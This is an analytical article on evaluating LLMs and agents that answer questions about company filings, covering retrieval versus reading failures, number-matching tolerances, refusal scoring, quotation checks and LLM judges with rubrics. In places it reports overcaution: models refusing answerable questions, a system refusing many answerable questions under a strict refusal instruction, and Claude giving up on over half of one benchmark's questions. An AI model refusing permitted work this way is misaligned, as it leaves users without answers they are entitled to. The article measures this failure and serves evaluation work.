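Several things changed between 2023 and 2026, and no published experiment separates all their effects. Repeated searching probably made the largest difference. *AgenticRAG* compares a score of 24.24% for the traditional method with 92% for the agent, but 24.24% isn't a whole number of questions out of 150, so it probably comes from a different sample or marking method. Another test in the paper, on questions from the StackExchange websites, gives cleaner evidence. It used the same search engine throughout, and a single query put a right document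 first only 8.4% of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could search repeatedly and open documents, the figure was 49.6%.

The task also got easier in some ways. The Microsoft agent searched 84 filings, while GPT-4-Turbo's index had 360, so there were fewer similar documents to mistake for the right one. The questions had been public for more than two years. People marked all the answers by hand in 2023, whereas most later teams used an LLM judge, often with generous instructions. The judge in *RIT-RAG* (2026) accepts two numbers as similar if one can be rounded to the other, and accepts an answer if the correct figure can be inferred from it. Under those rules, "about 8%" would count as correct for Harrow's growth of 8.4%. A rise from 19% to 92% is far too large for lenient marking to explain, but it could easily account for differences of a few points between the 2026 systems.

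An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software around the model that controls its instructions, tools and memory. Zhu and colleagues had a coding model improve a harness for questions on US Treasury documents, which raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on 49 questions. When they changed the format of the search results but kept the same questions and documents, the improved harness scored 5.1 points below the original. The exact figures are unreliable with so few questions, but a bank whose documents look different from the benchmark's may not get the advertised performance.

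### Web search or a database

Kim and Huang's *FinRetrieval* has the largest difference between one model's scores under two set-ups. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 90.8% of the 500 questions correctly when it had web search and a structured database of company figures, and 19.8% with web search alone. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which sells the database. The questions and answers also come from that database, so a model with access to it is looking up figures in the source of the answer key.

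The other two models in the comparison had much smaller gaps:

| Model | With the database | Web search only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.6% | 69.2% |

Much of Claude's gap came from its search tool, which returned only short snippets from each page. The tools for GPT-5.2 and Gemini could open full pages and read tables in PDF filings. Claude also gave up on 55% of the questions, often after finding relevant information, and Kim and Huang attribute about 35 of the 71 points to giving up. A bank that saw only the headline comparison might buy a database when a tool that opens PDFs would have closed much of the gap.

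The model also had to search when it used the database, first identifying the company, then finding the right series of figures and requesting the right period. Claude answered 92.9% of questions correctly when its first search for the series succeeded and 76.6% when that search failed.

More recent agents seem to have less trouble finding things. In *FinFIRST* (2026), experts wrote 123 financial search tasks, each with a list of separate checks, and tested fifteen model configurations with the same tools. Calculating and assembling the final answer caused more trouble than finding the raw information. Claude Opus 5 passed 87.6% of the individual checks but met the strict standard for a whole task only 69.1% of the time. The St. Gallen finding that models read well and search poorly still fairly describes a system that searches once and passes on five passages, but it describes an agent that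 can search again much less accurately.

### Telling a search failure from a reading failure

A single score can't show a bank whether to replace its search system or its model. Running the same questions twice, once with gold context and once with retrieval, gets most of the way there. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions under both set-ups, with these results:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
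|---|---|---|
| Right with gold context | 74 | 16 |
| Wrong with gold context | 2 | 8 |

The model gets 90% with gold context and 76% with retrieval. In the 16 cases where only retrieval failed, the model can evidently read the passage, so the search is the most likely cause. The tester should check the log to see which passages the search returned. If the right passage was missing in 12 cases, those are search failures. In the other four, the model had the right passage but answered incorrectly, perhaps because it took a figure from a similar passage about another year. Gold context hides these reading failures because it leaves out the distracting passages.

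A person needs to check the eight questions that the model got wrong both times. The model may have misread the passage, or the answer key may be wrong. The search may also have failed on some of them, but fixing it wouldn't have produced a right answer. The two questions that the model got right only with retrieval are also worth reading, since the gold context may have left out something that the search found, such as Harrow's note.

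Because a model's answers vary between runs, some questions will land in the wrong cell by chance. Repeating both set-ups a few times will show which ones. The same comparison works for an agent, using the list of pages it opened instead of the list of passages. If the filings fit in the context window, the tester can also rerun the 12 search failures with the whole filing in the prompt. If the model gets most of them right, the simplest fix may be to stop searching within the filing.

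## Marking answers that are a single figure

A program can mark most answers that consist of one figure. It has to find the figure in the reply, convert it to the same units as the answer key and allow for rounding. A mistake in any of these steps can change a model's score by more than the difference between two models' scores.

Suppose that a tester asks about Harrow Tools: "What was the quarter's operating margin?" The key is 15.0%, and four models get it wrong.

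| Reply | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | The model used the nine-month columns | Wrong period |
| 0.15% | The model divided 62 by 412, got 0.15 and added a percent sign | Wrong scale |
| 10.7% | The model removed the licence settlement, though the question didn't ask it to | Unrequested adjustment |
| "The filing does not give the margin" | The model declined, though it could have divided 62 by 412 | Refusal of an answerable question |

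These failures need different fixes, so it helps to record them separately. *Fin-RATE* (2026), for example, has separate error labels for rounding, units and periods. The 10.7% is arguably the most useful number in the table, but without explanation it would mislead a reader who asked for the reported margin. The marker has to accept as correct a reply that gives 15.0% and adds that the margin was 10.7% without the settlement.

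### Reading the number and converting it

That longer reply contains two percentages and may also contain the figures 62 and 412. One solution is to make the model answer in a fixed form, with separate fields for the value, unit and page. Another is to have an LLM judge pick out the answer.

Kim and Huang gave their judge, GPT-5.2, a checklist for marking answers that are a single figure. If a reply contains several values, the judge takes the one that matches the question's period and unit, and chooses values in tables over values in prose. It reads brackets as a minus sign, the usual convention in accounts, and treats words such as "outflow" the same way. Before comparing figures, it removes commas and converts thousands to millions. Under these rules, "$412 million" and "$0.412 billion" count as the same answer.

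Kim and Huang rechecked all 524 replies that the judge had failed in the set-ups with database access and found that 13 were right. Most of these 13 mistakes by the judge involved signs, rounding or replies that gave the figure in several formats. They did not recheck the replies that the judge had passed, so the number of wrong answers it passed is unknown.

Careless conversion can hide a scale error. If the correct answer is 15%, a marker can reasonably accept a bare 0.15. But a program that strips the percent sign before comparing will also accept 0.15%, which is a hundred times too small. The marker should convert only from the unit stated in the reply, rather than trying different scales until one matches.

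### How close is close enough

Most testers allow a small relative error, which is the difference between the answer and the key divided by the key:

relative error = |answer − key| / |key|

*FinLFQA* (2025) allows an error of 1%, so 3.965 matches 3.97. *FinChain* (2025), which marks each step of a calculation, tried tolerances from zero to 75% and found that marks given at 5% agreed best with experts' ratings of the reasoning. The correlation was 0.64 at 5%, slightly higher than the 0.60 at 1%.

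For a final answer, a 5% tolerance is too loose. Harrow's nine-month margin of 14.3% is 4.7% away from the correct 15.0%, so an answer for the wrong period would pass. Nine-month operating income was 171 this year and 168 the year before, a difference of less than 2%. A company's figures often change little from one period to the next, and the tolerance has to be smaller than that change. With a 1% tolerance, the marker would accept anything from 14.85% to 15.15%, which covers rounding and excludes 14.3%. It's also sensible to state the precision in the question, for example "to one decimal place".

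The choice of tolerance can change the results considerably. Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval* scored the same replies from 2025 chatbots at several levels. ChatGPT got 64.2% with an exact match, 76.2% within 1% and 89.5% within 20%. Claude Opus 4.1, using only web search, rose from 31.4% with an exact match to 67.5% within 1%, but the scores with a tolerance, unlike the exact-match score, presumably leave out refusals. Claude refused 159 of the 500 questions, so it can't have answered more than 68.2% of the full set correctly at any tolerance, yet Daloopa reports 86.3% within 20%.

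### Scoring refusals

Plain accuracy puts GPT-4-Turbo level with Llama 2 in the 2023 test that Fortune reported, at 29 out of 150, although Llama 2 gave 104 wrong answers and GPT-4-Turbo only 20. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses a formula that separates the two models:

score = (correct − *t*/(1 − *t*) × wrong) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of questions and *t* is the minimum confidence required for the model to answer. A refusal scores zero. With *t* at 0.5, a wrong answer cancels one right answer, and with *t* at 0.75 it cancels three. Under this penalty, answering raises the model's score on average only if its chance of being right, *p*, is greater than *t*.

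At *t* = 0.5, GPT-4-Turbo scores 0.06 and Llama 2 scores −0.50. At *t* = 0.75, they score −0.21 and −1.89, so a bank with that standard would have done better with a system that refused every question.

The formula suits questions that have an answer. If the report doesn't contain the figure, refusing is correct, and those questions need their own score. *MARO* (2026), a test on Korean policy reports, included a system that refused all ten unanswerable questions in each run, but also 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. About half of those unnecessary refusals came after the search had found supporting evidence, so the likely cause was a strict instruction to refuse when unsure.

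Refusals are also hard to recognise automatically, because models often hedge instead of declining outright. In *MARO*, an LLM judge matched human judgements of whether a reply was a refusal for only 45 of 80 replies to unanswerable questions. A set of fixed rules matched them for 67.

### Asking for a page and a quotation

A model can give the right figure after reading the wrong part of a report. Harrow's operating margin was also 15.0% in the same quarter of the previous year, so a model that read the wrong column would still give the answer in the key. Mansouri and colleagues built FinRank around this problem. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) scores a FinRank answer as correct only if its content is right and it cites at least one passage on the list of supporting passages.

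Many testers ask the model for the page number and an exact quotation to support its answer. A program can check both without an answer key, so a bank can use the same check in daily work, where no key exists. The check should ignore differences in spacing, typography and capital letters. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) cites a study of ten models in which 50.6% of quotations from the management discussion and analysis (MD&A) matched the source exactly, and 95.6% matched when these differences were ignored.

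### Filing-Evidence

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tests how far such a check can be trusted. Its benchmark, Filing-Evidence, has 1,000 questions on 90 recent 10-Ks and 10-Qs from 45 large US companies, with answers taken from the companies' XBRL tags. The ten models tested are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so a firm could use them without sending its documents elsewhere.

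Each question comes with three pages in random order: the one with the answer, an adjacent page and an unrelated one. The model returns a value, its scale, a page number and a quotation, or "not found". A program then checks that the reply is in the right format, that the model was shown the cited page, that the quotation appears on that page and that the value appears in the quotation.

Accuracy is the share of the 875 answerable questions for which the model gives the right value and evidence that passes the checks. A confident-wrong answer gives a wrong value for an answerable question but still passes every check. In the plain set-up, the model answers once. In the retry set-up, if an answer fails a check, the program reports which one and the model gets one more attempt. In the reasoning set-up, available for only some models, the model works through the problem at length before answering.

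| Model | Accuracy: plain | Retry | Reasoning | Confident-wrong per 1,000: plain | Retry | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 84.5% | 74.6% | 36 | 36 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% | 77.4% | 80.7% | 112 | 118 | 56 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3% | 76.2% | 81.3% | 64 | 72 | 38 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9% | 73.0% | 82.3% | 110 | 111 | 61 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 66.7% | 69.6% | – | 77 | 86 | – |
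| Gemma-3-12B | 61.4% | 64.3% | – | 117 | 134 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 62.7% | – | 102 | 124 | – |
| Phi-4 | 57.3% | 60.8% | – | 151 | 167 | – |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3% | 42.4% | 54.4% | 105 | 105 | 72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1% | 17.3% | – | 70 | 70 | – |

On the answerable questions, these figures imply that about 5% of the answers that pass the checks are wrong for Qwen3.5-9B in the plain set-up, and 23% for Phi-4. The confident-wrong counts leave out 73 cases, across all ten models, in which the requested figure was not in the pages but the model gave another figure from those pages and passed every check.

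Accuracy varied widely with the kind of content. The averages below are for the plain set-up, in which Qwen3.5-9B was the best model overall.

| Content | Average of ten models | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Main statements, current period | 79% | 94% |
| Quarter or year to date | 72% | 96% |
| Tables in the notes | 67% | 88% |
| Main statements, earlier period | 67% | 93% |
| Units and per-share figures | 50% | 79% |
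| Business segments | 46% | 71% |
| Figures in prose | 41% | 58% |
| Absent figures ("not found" is correct) | 93% | 99% |

A test limited to the main statements would therefore overstate the models' accuracy. It could also lead people to choose the wrong model for some work, since gpt-oss-20b got 73% of the prose questions right, well ahead of Qwen.

### Why a genuine quotation can support a wrong answer

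The ten models gave 944 confident-wrong answers in the plain set-up. Of these, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% gave a figure from the right line but the wrong period or column, and 13% used the wrong item.

One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to 30 September 2025. Qwen quoted the correct line, which contains the figures (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145. It answered −2,874 million, but the answer key gives 3,145. If the columns are in the usual order, with the quarter first and the current year before the previous one, Qwen gave the figure for the nine months to 30 September 2026.

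The quotation was genuine and contained the figure, so every check passed. Harrow's table has the same layout. Its line "Operating income 62 57 171 168" would support any of the four numbers equally well, and it doesn't show whether they are in thousands or millions.

Retrying raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it did not reduce the number of confident-wrong answers for any model, and it increased them significantly for four models. If the program reports that the value is missing from the quotation, the model can quote another line that contains the value. Retrying gave Llama-3.1-8B 34 more right answers and 22 more confident-wrong ones.

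Reasoning worked better. It reduced confident-wrong answers for all five ranked models that offer it, four of them significantly, and raised accuracy for four. Qwen's accuracy fell because it reached the 8,192-token limit on 180 questions, often without producing a usable answer. On the answerable questions it finished, it scored 85.1%, compared with 84.4% for the plain set-up on the same questions. Reasoning is also slower and more expensive, because the models generated 8 to 67 times as much text.

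Nandula lists several limits. An AI assistant reviewed samples of the questions, and Nandula did not independently verify the full sample. A planned manual check of the error categories did not take place, so the 57% and 30% depend on rules in the grading program. For 30 of the answerable questions, the page with the answer lacked units, so the scale was partly guesswork. Leaving out those questions lowers the 57% only to 54%. Each model had one run with one prompt, and supplying three pages removes nearly all the difficulty of searching. The program also ignored plus and minus signs, because filings display negative numbers inconsistently, so a loss reported as a profit would have counted as correct.

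### Looking for the figure on the page

Tesseract Academy tested a simpler check on older answers. The public release of FinanceBench includes 2,400 answers from sixteen model set-ups. Human labellers marked 1,135 as right, 528 as wrong and 737 as refusals. Tesseract Academy took the 1,617 answers that attempted a figure, 31.2% of which were wrong, and flagged those whose figure did not appear in the source.

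| Where the program looked | Answers flagged | Share of wrong answers caught | Flagged answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence page | 39.5% | 57.4% | 45.5% |
| The whole filing | 4.1% | 3.6% | 27.3% |

The median filing in this set contains 1,270 different numbers, compared with 69 on the evidence page, so almost any plausible wrong figure will appear somewhere in the filing by coincidence. Searching the whole filing was no better than flagging answers at random, since the flagged answers were wrong slightly less often than answers overall.

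The check on the evidence page raised the accuracy of the remaining answers from 68.8% to 78.0%, but it held back two in five answers. More than half of those were right. Many correct answers, like Harrow's 15.0%, are calculated and appear nowhere in the filing. The check also used the page that FinanceBench lists as evidence, whereas a bank would have to use whatever page its model cited or its search returned, which could be the wrong one.

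Tesseract Academy tried excusing an answer whose figure was missing from the page if simple arithmetic on the numbers it cited could produce that figure. This excused 629 of the 638 such answers, because even a few numbers can be combined in many ways. Checking the arithmetic that a model writes out is more reliable. Answers with an error in that arithmetic were wrong 91% of the time, but only 1.4% of answers had one.

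### What a stronger check needs

Nandula suggests making the model quote the column header and the statement of units as well as the line. For Harrow's operating income, the model would have to quote "Quarter, this year", the line containing 62 and "in millions of dollars". A program could then confirm that 62 is under that header, that the header matches the period in the question and that the scale is right. This would catch the wrong-column and wrong-scale errors that made up most of the confident-wrong answers, but not the 10.7% margin, which comes from the right column and uses a different definition.

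The program has to match each figure to its header, and ordinary text extraction often loses this link. *The Stanford EDGAR Filings Dataset* (Bettencourt, Ding and Giesecke, 2026) explains that filing software commonly splits one number across three table cells, with the opening bracket in the first, the digits in the second and the closing bracket in the third. If the extraction drops the brackets, a loss becomes a profit. Headers that run over several lines break up in a similar way. When GPT-5.4 rebuilt 100 complex tables from extracted text, it recovered 94.5% of their content and structure from a format that preserved the layout and 70.4% from a generic one. Extraction may therefore cause some column errors before the model reads the text. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test on US Treasury documents, also found that more carefully structured documents raised agents' scores by an average of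 16.1% in relative terms.

XBRL tags avoid much of this difficulty and give amounts in whole dollars. Markelevich (2025) reports that, across 5,000 annual reports, a model made scale errors on 8.16% of figures from plain text, 5.81% from web-formatted filings and 0.11% from tagged data. The overall error rate fell less, from 18.24% with plain text to 9.19% with tags, according to Thomson Reuters. A tag prevents confusion between thousands and millions, but the model can still choose the wrong tag.

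*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses tags to check answers after the model has given them. A language model first identifies the figure's period, unit and scale, and provides a quotation for each input. Ordinary programs then discard any quotation that isn't in the source, compare the figures with the tagged data and recalculate totals. The system accepts the answer, rejects it or leaves it undecided.

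On 600 answers about subtotals in financial statements, *FinVerify* rejected 94 of 96 wrong figures and accepted one. It also rejected 17 right answers. This test is close to the best case for such a system, because the tags contain the parts of each subtotal and the rule for adding them up. On 67 FinanceBench questions, many of which involve definitions, it rejected only 11 of 22 wrong answers, accepted four and gave no verdict on seven. Some of the four it accepted may have been right, since one gave 20.0 where the answer key had "approximately $20 billion".

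*FinVerify* was more accurate than an LLM judge on both sets, but the judge did not have the tagged data. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with the same evidence would have been a fairer comparison.

### The same errors in frontier models

The models in Filing-Evidence are small, and the strongest commercial models make fewer of these mistakes. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions. It marked each figure in a reply twice, once for whether its digits matched the source and once for whether it referred to the right company, item, period, unit and group. It calls a figure that passes only the first check "right number, wrong account".

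| Source | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| Executives' deferred pay | 1.0% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Investment managers' shareholdings | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |

The percentages are shares of all the figures the program could score. On ordinary financial statements the error is now uncommon, at least for the two strongest models. The shareholding reports are harder because a figure's meaning can depend on rules that aren't printed beside it. For example, when asked how many Take-Two shares the Point72 group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was the holding of one firm in the group. The group held 2,854,645 in total.

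The remaining errors on company documents are much like those of the small models. Claude read JPMorgan's deferred-pay figure of $542 as thousands and reported $0.54 million. DeepSeek took Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt from a first-quarter report and gave it as the figure for the end of the financial year. For ExxonMobil's current debt, Claude reported 4,892 instead of 4,955 because it used a narrower category of debt. That answer is 1.3% too low, so a marker with a 5% tolerance would have accepted it.

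"Right number, wrong account" errors made up between 68% and 82% of the figures each model got wrong. The definition is broad enough to include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, but the share is still 54% to 72% without those cases. Kim and Huang found a similar pattern in late-2025 models with access to a database. Confusing reporting periods caused 43% of these models' 501 errors, choosing a similar but wrong item caused 17%, and sign errors caused 7%.

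The *NumTrace* results also depend on how readily each model answers, because the error rates cover only the figures a model gave. Claude and GPT-6 Astra refused to give about 17% to 18% of the figures requested, while DeepSeek refused to give 3.3%. Limited search accounts for some of the errors and perhaps some of the refusals.

Fixing the marking program changed Claude's score by more than any difference between Claude and GPT-6 Astra. With the first version of the program, 70.8% of Claude's figures passed the check on what they referred to. Zhu and colleagues then read a sample of the failures and found 18 kinds of fault in the program, such as counting refusals as missing answers. After they fixed these, 93.8% of the figures passed, although Claude's replies had not changed.

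## Marking answers that compare companies or years, or need judgement

A program can check whether an answer gives Harrow's margin as 15.0%, but not whether it correctly explains that the business became less profitable, because many different paragraphs could do that. An answer could also give the right figure, 10.7%, and draw the wrong conclusion from it. A person or an LLM therefore has to read each answer. In the large tests, LLM judges do most of this reading because people would take too long.

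Even questions about numbers can need a judge. In *SECQUE*, Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues (2025) ask how Nvidia's interest coverage ratio, the number of times profit covers the interest bill, changed between its 2023 and 2024 financial years. Their answer key uses operating income divided by interest expense, which gives 16.1 for 2023 and 128.3 for 2024. Some analysts instead add interest expense back to profit before tax, then divide by interest expense, which gives 17.0 and 132.6. Both methods show a roughly eightfold improvement, but a program with a 1% tolerance would reject the second. A judge can accept it if the instructions allow for other definitions. Ben Yoash and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions may have more than one correct calculation, though the key has only one.

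### Labels, scales and rubrics

In the simplest method, the judge reads the question, the answer key and the model's answer, then picks a label. Ben Yoash and colleagues use three labels: 0 for incorrect, 1 for partly correct and 2 for correct. *Fin-RATE*, which tests comparisons between companies and between years, uses four. A "partial" answer leaves out something important but contains no factual error, an "incorrect" one contains an error or a contradiction, and a "failure" is empty or off topic. Separating partial from incorrect answers is useful because a reader can ask about a gap but may never notice an error.

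The *Fin-RATE* judges also rate each answer from 1 to 5 for coverage, reasoning, factual consistency, clarity and depth. These scales show which qualities drop as questions get harder. Average clarity was 1.26 points lower on comparisons between companies than on questions about a single passage, and factual consistency was 1.07 points lower. The scales are less useful for deciding whether an answer is good enough to use, because a score such as 3 for depth has no exact meaning.

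With a rubric, the judge decides only whether the answer meets each check. One *Fin-RATE* question asks how Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, and Veracyte, which sells medical tests, described the effects of Covid-19 in their risk disclosures. The rubric's two checks are that the answer describes Eagle's risk as potential and indirect, through lower demand from construction, and Veracyte's as an actual loss of business because patients' procedures were deferred. Many rubrics also give each check points, so that a minor detail counts for less than the conclusion.

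When marking only adds up points, an answer can earn many of them for background facts and still get the main thing wrong. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* deals with this by naming some checks as "dealbreakers". An answer that fails one of these gets zero for the whole question.

Any of these methods can use a panel of judges. Ben Yoash and colleagues call the same model five times, which reduces random variation but not the model's consistent biases. Vals AI uses one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so a bias peculiar to one company's models has less effect.

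### Two answers about Harrow

Suppose that the question is "Did Harrow's business become more profitable in the third quarter than a year before?" One model replies:

"Harrow's operating margin was 15.0%, the same as the year before. Revenue included a one-off licence settlement of $20 million, which had no associated costs. Profitability was steady."

Another replies:

"No, it became less profitable. Without a one-off gain, the operating margin was only 10.7%."

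A tester might mark them with this rubric:

| Check | Points | "Steady" answer | "Less profitable" answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives this quarter's reported margin, 15.0% | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Gives the margin a year before, 15.0% | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Identifies the $20 million licence settlement | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Notes that the settlement had no associated cost | 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Gives the margin without the settlement, 10.7% | 4 | Fail | Pass |
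| Concludes that the underlying business became less profitable | 5 | Fail | Pass |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 9 |

The better answer depends on how the tester turns the checks into a score:

| Marking rule | "Steady" answer | "Less profitable" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of points | 55% | 45% |
| Conclusion only | 0% | 100% |
| Share of points, with the conclusion as a dealbreaker | 0% | 45% |
| Every check must pass | 0% | 0% |

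The "steady" answer gets more points although it misleads the reader. An analyst who planned to check the working might still find it more useful, because it contains every fact needed to reach the right conclusion, but a lender who read only the reply would be better off with the other answer. Under the strictest rule, the two are equally bad.

The number of points for each check is also a matter of opinion. Moving one point from each of the first two checks to the conclusion would put the "less profitable" answer ahead by 11 to 9.

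### How closely judges agree with experts

Three financial experts wrote the SECQUE questions, and two more reviewed them. Of the 565 questions, 220 ask for comparisons or trends and 188 for ratios. The judge is GPT-4o, which marks each answer 0, 1 or 2 five times. Ben Yoash and colleagues add up the five marks and convert the total back to a label:

- 6 or more: correct
- 4 or 5: partly correct
- 3 or less: incorrect

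Five marks of 1 add up to 5, so a total of 6 requires at least one mark of 2. In the trial, the five marks for an answer never differed by more than 1, so a single vote for "correct" was enough when the other four were for "partly correct". The rule tends to be generous, and it matched the experts better than a majority vote did.

To test the judge, the researchers asked financial experts to mark 124 answers to 62 questions. Of the answers that the judge called correct, the experts agreed on 90.5% (its precision). Of the answers that the experts called correct, the judge found 80% (its recall). The F1 score combines the two:

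F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.85

The judge agreed with the experts on 75% of answers across all three labels. It was better at recognising fully correct answers than at telling partly correct ones from incorrect ones, so a leaderboard that gives marks for partly correct answers would be less reliable than one that counts only fully correct ones.

The 62 questions were hard cases, chosen because automated judges had scored them differently, so agreement on the full set is probably higher. But the researchers picked the cut-offs of 6 and 4 to fit these same 124 answers, which inflates the measured agreement. The panel also did only slightly better than a single call to GPT-4o, which agreed with the experts on 71% of answers, about five fewer out of 124.

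The choice of judge made a much larger difference. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, recall fell to 46.5%, so the judge rejected more than half of the answers that the experts had accepted. A tester who used it would underestimate every model.

The wording of the tested model's instruction can have a similar effect. A more targeted, finance-specific instruction roughly halved the average answer length and reduced the share of answers that the judge called correct from 69% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 64% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini. The shorter answers probably left out things that were in the key. These models are now old, but the problem still affects anyone who marks brief answers against a detailed key.

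For *Fin-RATE*, researchers compared three judges with people on 4,500 questions:

| Judge | Single passage | Comparing companies | Tracking across years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.3% | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.1% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| All three, weighted | 88.8% | 90.4% | 90.5% |

The researchers chose the weights that best matched the human marks. GPT-5 got 74% of the vote on comparison and tracking questions, and DeepSeek got 70% on single passages. The panel helped on single passages, but on comparison and tracking questions it agreed with people hardly more often than GPT-5 did alone. As with SECQUE, the researchers fitted the weights to the same sample they used to report agreement.

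All three judges were also among the models being tested, and GPT-5 had the deciding vote on the two types of question where it came first. GPT-5 agreed with people often enough that favouring its own answers is unlikely to explain the size of its lead. But testers comparing models only a few points apart should use judges that aren't being tested themselves.

### Comparing companies and following them over time

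The 7,500 questions in *Fin-RATE* draw on 2,472 filings by 43 companies from 2020 to 2025. A third of them ask about a single passage, a third compare companies in the same year, and a third follow one company across several years. In its main test, *Fin-RATE* gave 17 models the gold context.

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions. For comparisons and multi-year questions, it first summarised each section and worked from the summaries, so a fact missing from a summary is unlikely to appear in the answer key. Two models checked the results, and people then confirmed each question and recalculated its numbers. The researchers say that the comparisons stay within one sector, but the printed example pairs Eagle, which makes building materials, with Veracyte, which makes medical tests, and few analysts would compare the two.

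| | Single passage | Comparing companies | Tracking across years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 28.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 43.5% | 2.4% | 10.2% |
| Fin-R1 | 57.5% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 28.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |

The percentages count only fully correct answers. Average accuracy is 18.6 points lower for comparisons between companies than for single passages, and 14.35 points lower for tracking across years. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures. People also did worst on comparisons, but their accuracy fell by only about 10 points.

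The length of the source material probably accounts for some of the models' decline on comparison questions. The material averages about 43,700 words for a comparison question, compared with 800 for a single-passage question. DeepSeek-V3 gave an empty or irrelevant answer to 1,517 of the 2,500 comparison questions but to only one of the single-passage questions. This looks more like difficulty with long prompts than an inability to compare companies. Asking the same comparison questions with short extracts would separate the two causes.

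GPT-5 seems to be the exception, with about 43% of its answers correct on all three types of question. But its wrong answers rose from 15% on single passages to 29% on comparisons, while its partial answers fell from 41% to 27%. A bank that looked only at the share of correct answers would miss this rise in errors. If partial answers earn half marks, GPT-5's score falls from 63.7% on single passages to 57.3% on comparisons and 59.3% on tracking. The judges' weights also differ between the types, which may partly explain why the share of correct answers stayed at about 43%.

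Fin-R1, a model trained for financial reasoning, beat every other model on single passages by at least 14 points but got only 83 of the 2,500 comparisons fully right. The researchers attribute the drop to finance models' training on single documents, which may teach them to fill gaps with familiar patterns. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose model, fell almost as far. A bank that needed a model for comparisons but tested only single passages would have chosen Fin-R1.

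Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the ways they failed are still worth testing for.

### Errors of comparison, company and trend

The researchers sorted the failures into thirteen types in four groups:

| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Search | Evidence missing; evidence ranked too low; evidence lost among distracting passages |
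| Writing the answer | Invention; self-contradiction; conclusions that go too far; failure to combine evidence |
| Figures | Rounding; units and scale; wrong period; wrong formula or arithmetic |
| Understanding | Misreading the question; losing track of a long text |

Invention is divided further into four types: invented figures, invented facts about one company, unsupported comparisons and unsupported trends. When the task changed from single passages to comparing companies, the 17 models together had 4,834 more cases of unsupported comparison and 3,964 more of confusing companies, people or measures. These totals are on the high side because an error counted if any of the three judges reported it.

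In questions about several years, misunderstanding the purpose of the question was the most common error (35% of errors). Typically, the model summarised each year separately when the question asked how something had changed. Such an answer can fail to answer the question even if every sentence in it is true. Invented trends made up 8% of errors and wrong periods 5%.

*Fin-RATE* reports a failure on a question that required the current ratio, which is a company's short-term assets divided by its short-term debts. The model invented the two amounts instead of taking them from the balance sheet. Its ratios moved in the opposite direction from the real ones, so its conclusion was also wrong.

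Another question compared the finances of two companies, Cadiz and Houston, in 2020. The model credited Cadiz with Houston's improvement in available cash and the financing behind it, although Cadiz's cash position had got worse. It also mixed in data from 2021. Much of the answer was true of one of the companies, so a marker that only checked whether each statement appeared somewhere in the material could have passed it.

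In the last failure, one region's share of revenue fell from 70% in 2022 to 65% in 2023. The model gave both figures but swapped the years, so its answer showed a rise instead of a fall. A rubric with separate checks for "70%" and "65%" would give it full marks for the figures. The rubric needs to check for "70% in 2022" and, separately, for the direction of the change.

Comparisons are even harder when the model relies on search, because it needs evidence about every company in the question. The researchers reran 500 questions of each type with five retrieved passages instead of the gold context. GPT-5's best results were 26.2% on single passages, 18.8% on tracking and 10.8% on comparisons. The comparison and tracking samples included only questions with at most five relevant passages, so scores on the full set might have been lower.

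For about three-quarters of the comparison questions, the search found none of the right passages. Keyword search found the right year 94% of the time, compared with 75% for search by meaning, because a year is a distinctive word. It did worse than search by meaning at finding evidence on several companies at once, at 10% compared with 24%. Searching separately for each company is an obvious remedy, and an agent can do that without being told.

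### Finance Agent v2 and its replacement

Finance Agent v2 gives the model six tools, including a search of SEC filings and a calculator, and two hours for each of its 927 questions. The main score is the weighted share of checks passed, but any answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero. A second score, called all-pass, counts only answers that pass every check.

On 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4% on the main score, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 61.4%. The best score for each kind of work varied much more:

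| Category | Typical work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Compare results with forecasts and earlier guidance | 84.8% |
| General qualitative | Summarise and compare sections of filings | 83.4% |
| General quantitative | Extract reported figures and calculate from them | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | Relate share price moves to news | 79.7% |
| Disclosure analysis | Follow changes in wording and definitions over several years | 74.5% |
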